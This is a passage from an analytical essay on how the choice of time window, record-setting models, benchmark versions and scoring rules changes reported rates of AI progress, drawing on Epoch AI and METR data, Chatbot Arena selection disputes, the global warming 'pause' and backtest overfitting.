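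The apparent plateau ended by early September. The newsletter *Claude Fable and Mythos trim the verbiage* reported that Anthropic had made Claude Fable 5.1 generally available by then. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported that it scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

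Three analysts who all started at o1-mini and differed only in when they stopped would have reported different rates.

| End date | Record ECI on that date | Points a year since o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | 162.48 | 14.9 |
| 13 August 2026 | 162.48 | 13.5 |
| 9 November 2026 | 174 | 17.3 |

A frontier series normally leaves out the August figure because the series ends at the latest record, and the fit excludes the time since then. Epoch AI's line ends on 9 June, although the data run to mid-August.

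The November figure has a different weakness, because its two scores come from different versions of the index. Epoch AI still ties the scale to the same two models, but it has changed how it calculates the scores. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents the new method, which gives better-justified uncertainty ranges and allows direct comparisons between models. Bogaart and colleagues report that the change moved scores by only about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, and that no frontier model's score changed notably.

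GPT-6 Astra had 166 points in Lee's analysis but has 169 in the November newsletter. The new method and new benchmark results may each explain part of the difference. A shift of this size matters over a short window. The published scores of Claude Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November imply a rate of 27.5 points a year. If Fable 5 also gained 3 points in the newer version, the rate would be 20.3. An analyst should therefore take both scores from the same version of the index.

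The curve behind the index approaches 100% without reaching it, so the calculation has to lower perfect benchmark scores slightly. Tim H (2026) finds in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on how much those scores are lowered. This matters most for the strongest models, because they are the most likely to have perfect scores and they sit at the end of the series, where an error tilts the trend line most.

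The jump in November was still large. The September fit put the frontier at about 168 on 9 November, with the top of the 90% range almost exactly at 174. A score that high was unlikely if the old trend had continued, but Bogaart and colleagues rightly call it "just one data point". An analyst who ends her series there because of the jump repeats the August mistake in the other direction.

### The global warming "pause"

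Climate scientists long argued over the temperature trend measured from 1998. That year was exceptionally hot because of a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that raises temperatures worldwide. *Climate Change 2013*, a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, put warming at 0.05 °C per decade from 1998 to 2012, compared with 0.12 °C per decade from 1951 to 2012. It also gave the rates for 15-year periods that started slightly earlier.

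| First year of the 15-year window | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming (°C per decade) | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Moving the start of the window from 1996 to 1998 cuts the rate by almost two thirds. Much of this sensitivity comes from the weights. In a 15-year window, a first year that is 0.2 °C too warm lowers the slope by 0.05 °C per decade. The panel's 90% interval for the period from 1998 was −0.05 to 0.15 °C per decade, so the data were compatible with both slight cooling and warming faster than the average since 1951.

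A line fitted only to the years from 1998 also starts above the point where the line for the earlier years ends. The temperature appears to jump between the two lines, and neither slope includes the warming in that jump. If an analyst makes the lines meet, as is normal for a trend with a breakpoint, the later line has to include that warming.

The pause nevertheless became a large research topic. Risbey (2018) counts more than 200 articles in the climate literature that discussed it, and says they usually calculated a short-term trend over a decade or two and compared it with other periods or with expected trends. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, used five global temperature data sets (listed in Eco-Business' *Warming slowdown dismissed by top scientist*) to test whether the rate of warming had changed. They found no significant slowdown in a warming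 trend that had been steady since the 1970s. In a statement from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, Rahmstorf attributed the apparent slowdown to noise.

Rahmstorf and colleagues applied the same standard to claims that global warming had accelerated. Some people saw an acceleration because 2014, 2015 and 2016 had each set a heat record in most data sets, the first time three record years had come in a row. Rahmstorf and colleagues found that this streak was not statistical evidence of acceleration. An analyst could report a pause by measuring from 1998 to 2012, or a surge by measuring from 2012 to 2016, even though the data were consistent with a constant rate of warming throughout.

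Even if the data are consistent with a constant rate of warming, the rate may have changed. ClimateChangePost's *No slowdown no acceleration* notes that short-term fluctuations could have hidden smaller changes, and there probably was one. In *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, Foster and Rahmstorf (2025) removed the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun from the data, and found that temperatures rose faster after 2015 than in any earlier ten-year period since 1945. They had more years of data, and the adjustment reduced σ in the slope formula. The people who saw an acceleration in 2016 may have been right about the climate, but three hot years were too few to show it.

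### Investment strategies tuned to the past

Finance has a rough rule for how much searching a given amount of data can support. Investors often test a trading strategy on past prices (a backtest) and judge it by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of the returns. An annual Sharpe ratio of 1 would attract many investors.

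A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio over y years has a standard error of about 1/√y. Over five years that is about 0.45, so a worthless strategy would have to land more than two standard errors above zero to reach 1. A researcher who tries many strategies and keeps the best will eventually find one that does so by luck.

In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) advise trying no more than 45 independent versions of a trading strategy on five years of data, because they calculated that the best of 45 worthless versions has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1. The table applies the same reasoning to other numbers of trials.

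| Worthless strategies tried on five years of data | 1 | 10 | 45 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Sharpe ratio of the best | 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The limit on trials rises steeply with the amount of data. With two years of data, only about seven worthless strategies can be tried before the best of them is expected to reach a ratio of 1, compared with more than 700 for ten years. A computer can run 700 backtests in minutes, so even ten years of data give little protection against an automated search.

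The number 45 does not apply to AI trends, because time windows on one series overlap and model scores behave differently from daily returns. But luck also affects AI trends more when the history is short, as it is for both the winning backtest and the two half-year rates in the ECI data.

### When a short window is the right one

A short window is justified if the rate of progress has changed, because older data then describe conditions that no longer hold. Including them gives a precise but wrong estimate of the current rate. A line from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 rises by 11.2 points a year. If reasoning models lastingly sped up progress in September 2024, that figure is too low for the present, and Epoch AI is right to fit reasoning models separately.

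Pesaran and Timmermann (2007), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, studied this choice for economic forecasts. Including data from before a change introduces bias, a consistent error in one direction, but the extra observations reduce variance, the scatter due to chance. The paper shows that the best forecast can therefore use some data from before the change, even when the forecaster knows exactly when it happened.

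The same trade-off applies to estimating a trend's current rate. Suppose a company releases one model a quarter, each score has a noise of 3.5 points, and the true rate rises from 3 to 6 points a quarter. Five models have come out since the change, counting the one at the turning point. An analyst wants to estimate the new rate by fitting a straight line to the most recent scores.

| Models in the window | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
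|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias (points a quarter) | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −1.7 |
| Standard error | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Typical total error | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error. It is smallest with six models, one of which predates the change. The estimate from ten models is much less noisy but misses most of the speed-up. The estimate from four models has no bias, but its total error is larger than that of the estimate from seven.

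The best window depends on the size of the change. If the rate had risen only from 3 to 4 points a quarter, the analyst would do best with eight or nine models, because including the older ones would distort her estimate only slightly. If the rate had quadrupled to 12, she should use only the five recent ones.

To find the best window, an analyst needs to know when the trend changed and by how much, and she usually has to estimate both from the same noisy scores. If she mistakes noise for a change, she will throw away good data and get a worse estimate. It helps to have a reason for the start date that doesn't come from the scores. Epoch AI starts its current series with the first reasoning models, which anyone could have identified at the time as a new kind of system without looking at the index. Someone who starts in October 2025 because scores rose quickly afterwards has no evidence of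 a change except the scores, and GPT-5 Pro's low result could produce the same pattern.

Pesaran and Timmermann also proposed methods for forecasters who do not know when or how much the rate changed. One is to test each window length on past data and keep the one that best forecast the observations that followed. Another is to combine the forecasts from many windows, either giving more weight to those that have worked well or averaging them all equally. An equal average reacts more slowly to a real change than the ideal short window would, but it does not depend on one start date, so the analyst has less room to pick a convenient one.

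## How does the choice of models and benchmark versions change a trend?

Two analysts who use the same start and end dates can still report different rates if they count different models or take scores from different versions of a benchmark. Many trend charts include only the models that set a record. This is a reasonable way to track the best available AI, but it also makes the trend depend on luck and on how many models developers release.

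### Why records keep the lucky scores

A frontier series includes only models that set a new record, so it can never fall. It leaves out models that scored below the record, even if they were only unlucky, and keeps models that set a record by luck. Suppose a company releases eight equally capable models, each with a true score of 50% and a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. On average, 1.7 of the seven later models set a new record, and the record rises from 50% to 55%. A chart of all eight scores would usually look flat.

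Luck in record scores distorts a trend's slope only when the amount of luck changes, for example because developers release more models. If every record is 5 points too high, the whole line moves up and its slope stays the same. But suppose true ability rises by 5 points a year, and developers release four comparable models in each of the first two years and 12 in the third. The best of four scores is on average 3.6 points too high, and the best of 12 is 5.7 points too high. An analyst who plots each year's best score will typically find a rise of 5 points in the second year and 7.1 in the third, and may report that progress sped up by about 40%. If developers keep releasing 12 models a year, the yearly rise returns to 5 points.

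Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this kind of luck for real leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks, two of 173 models tied for first at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew random sets of tasks from the 500, ranked the models on each set, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After scaling the result to 500 tasks, they estimated that the leaders' scores were overstated by 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that.

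The overstatement would be nearly 5 points if all 173 models were equally good and their errors were independent. It is much smaller because most of the models are too weak to compete for first place and because an easy set of tasks raises every model's score without changing their order. On the 14 benchmarks Xu and colleagues examined, the overstatement ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. It shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

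Counting every release avoids this selection but makes the trend depend on what companies choose to sell. In September 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* recorded separate entries for three versions of OpenAI's GPT-6, named Astra, Sol and Luna. If small, cheap versions make up a growing share of releases, the average score can fall even though no product line has got worse. Scores for a single developer may also rise at a different rate from the industry's. Because no single rule for choosing models suits every question, Epoch AI repeated its acceleration tests under four different rules.

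### Testing 27 versions and publishing one

Selection can also take place before a model reaches the public chart, and it inflates a score just as keeping the best of several reruns does. If N equally capable candidates have scores with a standard error of σ, the best score exceeds their true level by an average of σ × e(N), where

e(N) = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. The integral averages over every possible value of the highest of the N scores.

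| Number of equal candidates | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess of the best (standard errors) | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.51 |

A single candidate has a 2.3% chance of scoring two or more standard errors too high. With 27 candidates, the chance that at least one does is 46%.

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and a lead of 100 points means a model should win about 64% of its votes against the other. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers were testing many private variants of their models there and publishing the score of only one. They counted 27 variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google between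 January and March 2025, and none from academic labs.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" doesn't show how much Meta gained from testing several models on Chatbot Arena and publishing only the best result, because the other scores were private. But it does report an experiment with multiple submissions. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

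The gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise. Their intervals extend about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and two such scores differ by 12 points on average. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high. The 38-point gap between the two larger models is a little over two standard errors, so it probably reflects a real difference as well as luck.

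Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from private testing, but the paper gives it as about 100 points with 10 variants in one place and about 50 points with 20 in another. With a standard error of 11 points, luck alone would add only 17 points with 10 variants and 21 with 20. Gains of 50 or 100 points require variants that really differ in how much voters like them.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary. It estimated that the boost is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and fades as new votes arrive. It pointed out that the intervals of the identical copies overlap, and that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also said that any developer could test several variants, and that helping developers find their best model is good. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since several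 of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Arena makes a good argument about how much luck affects the scores. Its point about overlapping intervals is weaker, because a developer who publishes only the higher of two equivalent scores still gains from the noise. The leaderboard had also recently listed a version of Llama 4 that differed from the public one. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Arena's statement that Meta had customised this model to please human voters and should have made that clearer. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response to the paper did not address the selection of the best score.

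Collecting new votes on the best-scoring variant removes the luck from its score but keeps any real advantage. Suppose the true scores of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 11 points, as large as the noise. The best measured score will then be about 31 points above the variants' average, and about half of that excess will be real. But that advantage may exist only on this leaderboard. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on different mixtures of data and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts drawn from Chatbot Arena. When 70% of the training data came from the Arena, the model won 49.9% of comparisons with a fixed rival, compared with 23.5% when none did. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objected that the result does not show what human voters would prefer, because an AI judge decides the winners on Arena-Hard.

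Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its policy dated 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after release. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, and once it begins testing a public model, it will not stop the test or withhold the score. Developers can still test several unreleased variants and receive the results privately, as Arena's capacity allows. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit each developer to a stated number of variants, perhaps three at a time. The policy includes neither change, so outside readers still can't tell how many variants a developer tested before choosing the one whose score was published.

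### How METR's revisions moved its series

Scores can also change after publication. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had made the curves slightly too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its results mainly determine the upper part of its curve, and flattening the curve moves its 50% point, and so its horizon, to longer tasks. A weak model fails most of the tasks, so the same error shortened its horizon. The mistake therefore exaggerated the growth in horizons from weak to strong models.

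The correction cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and changed older ones less. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes. Lowering the estimates at one end of a series changes the trend more when the window is short. If a horizon had appeared to double every six months, lowering only the last point by 20% would lengthen the doubling time to 6.5 months over a two-year window and to 7.2 months over a one-year window.

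The choice of tasks made a larger difference to Opus 4.6. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out cut the model's horizon by another 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by no more than 5–10%. The difference came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning tasks. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0–50% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86–100%. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the result just shows how much a few tasks can matter.

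Those few tasks have a large effect on the apparent rate of progress. Cotra puts the horizon of Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours and notes that Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. A rise from 5 to 12 hours in that time implies a doubling every two months. Without the public tasks, the rise is from 5 to 7.2 hours and the doubling time is nearly five months, assuming the horizon of Opus 4.5 stays near 5 hours.

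METR also tried other reasonable curve shapes, which lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised some 80% horizons by up to 100%. Treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task lowered recent 50% horizons by 10–15%. Most of these changes affect the newest models more than the older ones, because the newest models are closest to the limit of the task suite. So the doubling time over several years can be robust to these choices, as ErnestScribbler found, even though the rate over the last few models is not.

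### When a benchmark fills up

A benchmark is saturated when its top models score too close together to be ranked reliably. Scores rise more slowly as a benchmark nears that point. According to the curve Epoch AI fits to ARC-AGI, a rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 150 to 160 should add about 23 percentage points, but a rise from 160 to 170 should add only about 4. An analyst who tracked only ARC-AGI would report a sharp slowdown even if general capability had improved at a constant rate.

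*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that older benchmarks tend to be more saturated. Keeping the questions private made no consistent difference to saturation once the study accounted for age. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes the study's saturation index, which runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the scores of the top five models. A value of 0.9 or more counts as very high saturation. An analyst can use this kind of index to decide when to stop relying on a benchmark, rather than stopping when its trend becomes inconvenient.

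The usual remedy is a harder test, but this can bias the trend the other way. Suppose a new benchmark has the same slope as ARC-AGI and a difficulty of 165. The rise in ECI from 160 to 170, which added 4 points on the old test, would raise a model's score from 26% to 74% on the new one. People tend to adopt a new benchmark because current models do badly on it, so the fastest growth in its scores is often still to come. Someone who always follows the newest benchmark will therefore keep finding rapid progress, even though scores on each older benchmark eventually stall.

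METR's suite saturates differently because a time horizon has no maximum. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, so the data do little to limit how high the estimate for a very strong model can go, and it can be far too high as well as too low.

### Joining two versions of a test

To continue a series on a new version of a benchmark, an analyst needs models tested on both versions. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared METR's original task suite with its successor, using the seven models that had results on both. Each doubling of the horizon on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A doubling time of seven months on the old suite would therefore become 5.8 months on the new one, with no change in the models. The 95% interval for the conversion runs from 1.02 to 1.39, so the difference could be tiny or much larger. Costa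 estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference would require about 31 models with results on both suites.

When a trend spans two versions of a benchmark, its shape can also depend on the scale used for the scores. Six models in Costa's sample had scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The differences between models were about 31% larger on MMLU-Pro in percentage points, but about the same size in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones). An analyst who joined the two series would have to choose a scale, and that choice would determine whether progress seemed to speed up at the join. MMLU-Pro also requires more reasoning, so even a good conversion between the scores would link two somewhat different abilities.

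According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November 2026 update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. Longer tasks should help separate the strongest models, but anyone who compares these models' new horizons with older models' published ones could mistake a change in tasks for a change in ability.

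Arena also changed its Steerability score for AI agents on 30 September 2026. The old version counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that got things right the first time earned no credit. The new version gives credit for this. Arena says the newest frontier models need fewer corrections, so a series that switches definitions on that date could show a sudden improvement. Arena announced the change and promised to recalculate old scores, which would let an analyst use one definition throughout.

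Even without a new definition, a leaderboard can change because its questions and competitors change. Singh and colleagues found that the share of English prompts on Chatbot Arena fell from over 80% to nearly 50% in less than two years. They also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in votes, although only 47 models were officially listed as retired. They then simulated four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task. When one model retired before the mix of tasks shifted, the final ranking of the others changed, because the retired model's old results still counted but it had no results on the new mix.

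### Early versions and extra attempts

A point on a chart may also represent a different version of a model from the one people can use. The last point on METR's time horizon chart is an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. An early version may be weaker than the finished model, and the analyst has to decide which date to give it. If horizons double every four months, moving a point by one month has the same effect on the trend as changing its horizon by 19%. METR also listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models it had not measured, so the highest point on the chart was not necessarily the best public model.

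The number of attempts can also affect a trend, depending on how the analyst combines the results. If a model solves a task 30% of the time, its average success rate is 30% however many attempts it gets. If one success in five attempts counts as solving the task, the rate becomes 83%. A series that switches from the first rule to the second will show a jump even if the model hasn't changed.

Averaging avoids that bias, but unequal numbers of attempts can still affect a frontier series. Suppose the current record equals the true score of the model in the rerun example, whose scores vary by 2 points from run to run. The model then has a 16% chance of beating the record by at least 2 points with a single run, but only a 0.2% chance with the average of eight runs. Models with fewer runs are more likely to set false records. This matters little for METR because its numbers of attempts are close,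 typically eight per task in its March analysis compared with six now.

### Jumps that come from the metric

The best-known dispute over whether a metric can create a jump concerned the size of models, not their release dates. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported "emergent abilities", which small models lacked and which appeared suddenly once models passed a certain size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each symbol of a ten-symbol answer right independently with the same probability, and only a perfect answer counts. Raising that probability from 80% to 90% then raises the expected score from about 11% to 35%.

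| Accuracy per symbol | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect answers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 100% |

The upper row rises steadily, while the lower one stays nearly flat and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted such results using scores that gave partial credit, most of the jumps became smooth curves. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that Schaeffer's group accepted that some real discontinuities might exist.

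Later studies found some jumps that a smoother metric does not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced right-or-wrong scoring on two multiple-choice tests with the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer. Performance still began to rise only after the model's prediction error in training fell below a threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on addition many times from different random starting points. The results still fell into separate clusters under a continuous measure of error, so a jump between two models may partly depend on their random starting points.

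Evidence from a much larger set of models favours gradual change. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a re-analysis of two collections from a public leaderboard, with 1,186 and 4,569 models. None of the 12 benchmarks showed the sharp transition that Wei and colleagues reported. Whether particular abilities emerge suddenly remains open, but a jump on an all-or-nothing score is weak evidence that the underlying ability jumped too.

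The same applies when the horizontal axis shows release dates. In the table, an analyst who tracked perfect answers over six equally spaced releases would report a sharp acceleration, while one who tracked symbols would report none. Perfect answers may still be the right measure, since a program with one wrong symbol may not run. In that case the acceleration in usefulness is real, but it doesn't show that developers have started improving their models faster.

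## Has AI progress sped up since 2024?

METR researchers first reported in early 2025 that AI capabilities seemed to be improving faster than before, and well over a year of later results is now available to check that claim. METR's time horizon and the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have both grown faster since 2024. The estimated size and start date of the speed-up depend a good deal on the reporting window.

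### METR's doubling times by window

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about seven months for models released since 2019 and noted that the newest models were improving faster. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR put the faster rate at one doubling every three to five months, based on only six data points.

Six models were weak evidence that progress sped up in 2024. If METR's usual error of a factor of two either way is a 95% range, each model's estimate has a standard error of half a doubling. A line through six models spread evenly over a year then has a standard error of about 0.6 doublings a year, so the 2024 rate of 2.6 doublings a year was only 1.3 standard errors above the long-run rate of 1.8.

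More estimates followed as new models came out. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. Near the end of 2025, METR estimated that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since its paper, which implies a doubling every 3.5 months. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's revised task suite, found a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1) for models up to GPT-5.2.

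| Window | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 6.8 |
| 2024, as reported in March 2025 | 4.7 |
| 2024, as reported in August 2025 | 6.1 |
| January to August 2025 | 4.4 |
| March to December 2025 | 3.5 |
| Revised task suite, up to December 2025 | 4.3 |

Growth was faster in every recent window than in the long one. The long window also includes 2024, so this comparison understates the difference. The two figures for 2024 disagree, though sampling noise could easily produce a gap of that size. If the first is right, most of the speed-up had happened by the end of 2024, and if the second is right, most of it came in 2025.

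Some of these figures also predate a correction to METR's curve fitting that lowered recent horizons by up to 20% (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). If the last horizon in the nine-month comparison fell by the full 20%, the doubling time would be 4.0 months instead of 3.5.

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest results in an update on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America, summarising coverage in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months for the original chart and reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so this suggests that the faster pace has lasted but isn't evidence of further acceleration.

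### A break in April 2024

Epoch AI first analyzed the question using data up to December 2025. It found that the ECI record had risen 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before, and that growth in METR's time horizon had sped up by 40% in October 2024.

The 90% speed-up depends on a slow "before" period that contains few models, and their scores are very uncertain. In Epoch AI's table for that analysis, the score rises by 16.6 points a year from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The rate before April 2024 depends heavily on which model comes first in the window. These rates use only the first and last scores in each window.

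| First model in the window | Release date | Points a year to April 2024 | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 8 December 2021 | 9.9 | 1.7 |
| GLaM | 13 December 2021 | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.4 | 12 |

Every starting point gives an acceleration, but its size ranges from 1.7-fold to 12-fold. Starting five days later, at GLaM instead of Gopher, lowers the earlier rate by two points a year. GLaM's score has an interval of 89 to 116, so the ratio would be imprecise even if the later scores were exact. Epoch AI's ratio of 1.9 is near the bottom of the range because its comparison period covers about two years. An analyst who wanted a large ratio could have started at GPT-4, because the record hardly changed over the following year.

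### Testing eight curves by their forecasts

In April 2026, Epoch AI replaced the single break with its broader test of 128 combinations, in which three of the four measures had accelerated. The method limits several of the choices that can create a trend.

The four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI prepared the data for each measure in four ways.

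- Only models that set a record when they came out.
- The main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record.
- The record on each day, which stays flat between one record-setting model and the next.
- A daily record that rises in a straight line between those models. This prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each version. The slowest was one straight line. Another used two independent lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third was a single line that could bend once if the data justified it. The other five curved upwards, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic acceleration to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

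A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data left out of the fit. The eight quarterly scores from the invented company at the start illustrate this procedure, called expanding-window validation. A straight line fitted to A, B, C and D forecasts 40.5% for E and 43.1% for F. The actual scores were 45% and 52%, so the typical error over those six months is 7.1 points (the square root of the average squared miss). Adding E to the data makes the line steeper and reduces the error over the next six months to 4.2 points. The process repeats with one more score each time, and the curve with the smallest average error is judged best.

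The choice of how far ahead to forecast could also determine the winner. Epoch AI calculated errors for the next release alone and for all releases within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, but chose six months in advance as its main criterion. For the two versions of the data that consist of separate releases, it calculated errors per day as well as per release, so that periods with many releases would not dominate.

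Finally, Epoch AI checked whether the winning curve depended on a few data points. It left out one release at a time, or one block of 10% of the days in the daily data, and compared the curves again. It added any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials to the set of best-performing curves. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate check on close contests, and it doesn't produce a p-value.

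On the three measures that accelerated, the pair of separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best overall. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the test supports an acceleration much more firmly than any particular growth rate.

Epoch AI drew up its list of curves in 2026, when it was already clear that reasoning models had done well, so hindsight gave the winning curve some advantage even though its forecasts were tested on later data. Successive forecasts also share most of their data, and the daily versions add many more points but no models, so the 128 combinations are far from independent confirmations.

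The WeirdML result is hard to compare with the others because its earliest forecast started later. The earliest forecasts started from January 2024 for METR's time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI and September 2024 for the mathematics index, but from January 2025 for WeirdML. Reasoning models had been out for four months by then, so the straight line was already fitted to some of their scores. The line's success in forecasting WeirdML is therefore weak evidence that progress there was steady. Epoch AI also suggests that progress on WeirdML may really have differed, because the benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated their recent training on that kind of work.

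### When did the trend change?

The date of the break is much less certain than its existence. Epoch AI put the break in METR's series in October 2024, but an independent fit to METR's record-setting models put it in February or March. When the analyst repeatedly removed a random fifth of the models and refit the rest, 90% of the fitted dates fell between January 2023 and mid-May 2024, a range that excludes Epoch's October date.

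A fitted break is the point where two lines meet, so a small error in the height of either line can move it a long way:

shift in the date = error in height / difference in slope

Doubling times of seven and four months correspond to 1.7 and 3 doublings a year, a difference of 1.3. If the later trend line overstates time horizons by about 40%, or half a doubling, the estimated date of the break moves by almost five months. Errors of that size are common in METR's data.

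The date of the break matters mainly for identifying the cause. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. A break in October fits the idea that reasoning models caused the speed-up, but a break in March does not, because several models without a reasoning feature would already have been on the faster trend.

Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis avoids the problem by sorting models by type instead of date. It gives rates of 14 points a year for record-setting reasoning models and 6 for the others, a ratio of 2.3 that falls to 1.3 without GPT-4. The remaining non-reasoning models all date from 2024 or early 2025, so the smaller ratio is some evidence of a change that began before o1.

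Reasoning models clearly brought a jump in scores. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.67, less than a week after Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had set the record for non-reasoning models with 135.16. An analyst who combines the two groups and measures the overall record from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 gets 15.8 points a year, which is faster than the rate for either group on its own because it includes the jump between them.

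Even an exact date for a speedup would not show what caused it. Epoch AI notes that within a few months developers began to use more computing power when models answer questions, relied more on reinforcement learning (training by reward), and released models that write out their reasoning. The effects of these changes are hard to separate in the data.

### One bend or continuing acceleration?

A one-time speedup has different implications from continuing acceleration. If the trend on METR's logarithmic scale bent upward once, the doubling time became shorter and then stayed constant. If the trend keeps bending upward, the doubling time keeps shrinking, which is called superexponential growth.

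*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to the results from METR's revised suite: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve that levels off. The curves fitted almost equally well but gave very different forecasts. The table shows the average dates at which the time horizon would reach one month and 125 years of human work. Some forecasters associate the 125-year threshold with fully automated coding.

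| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |

The S-curve almost never reaches either threshold. For the other three, the earliest and latest dates are ten months apart at the nearer threshold and more than two and a half years apart at the farther one. Some forecasts are even more sensitive. METR notes that changing the assumption about how strongly growth accelerates in the AI Futures timelines model can move the forecast arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

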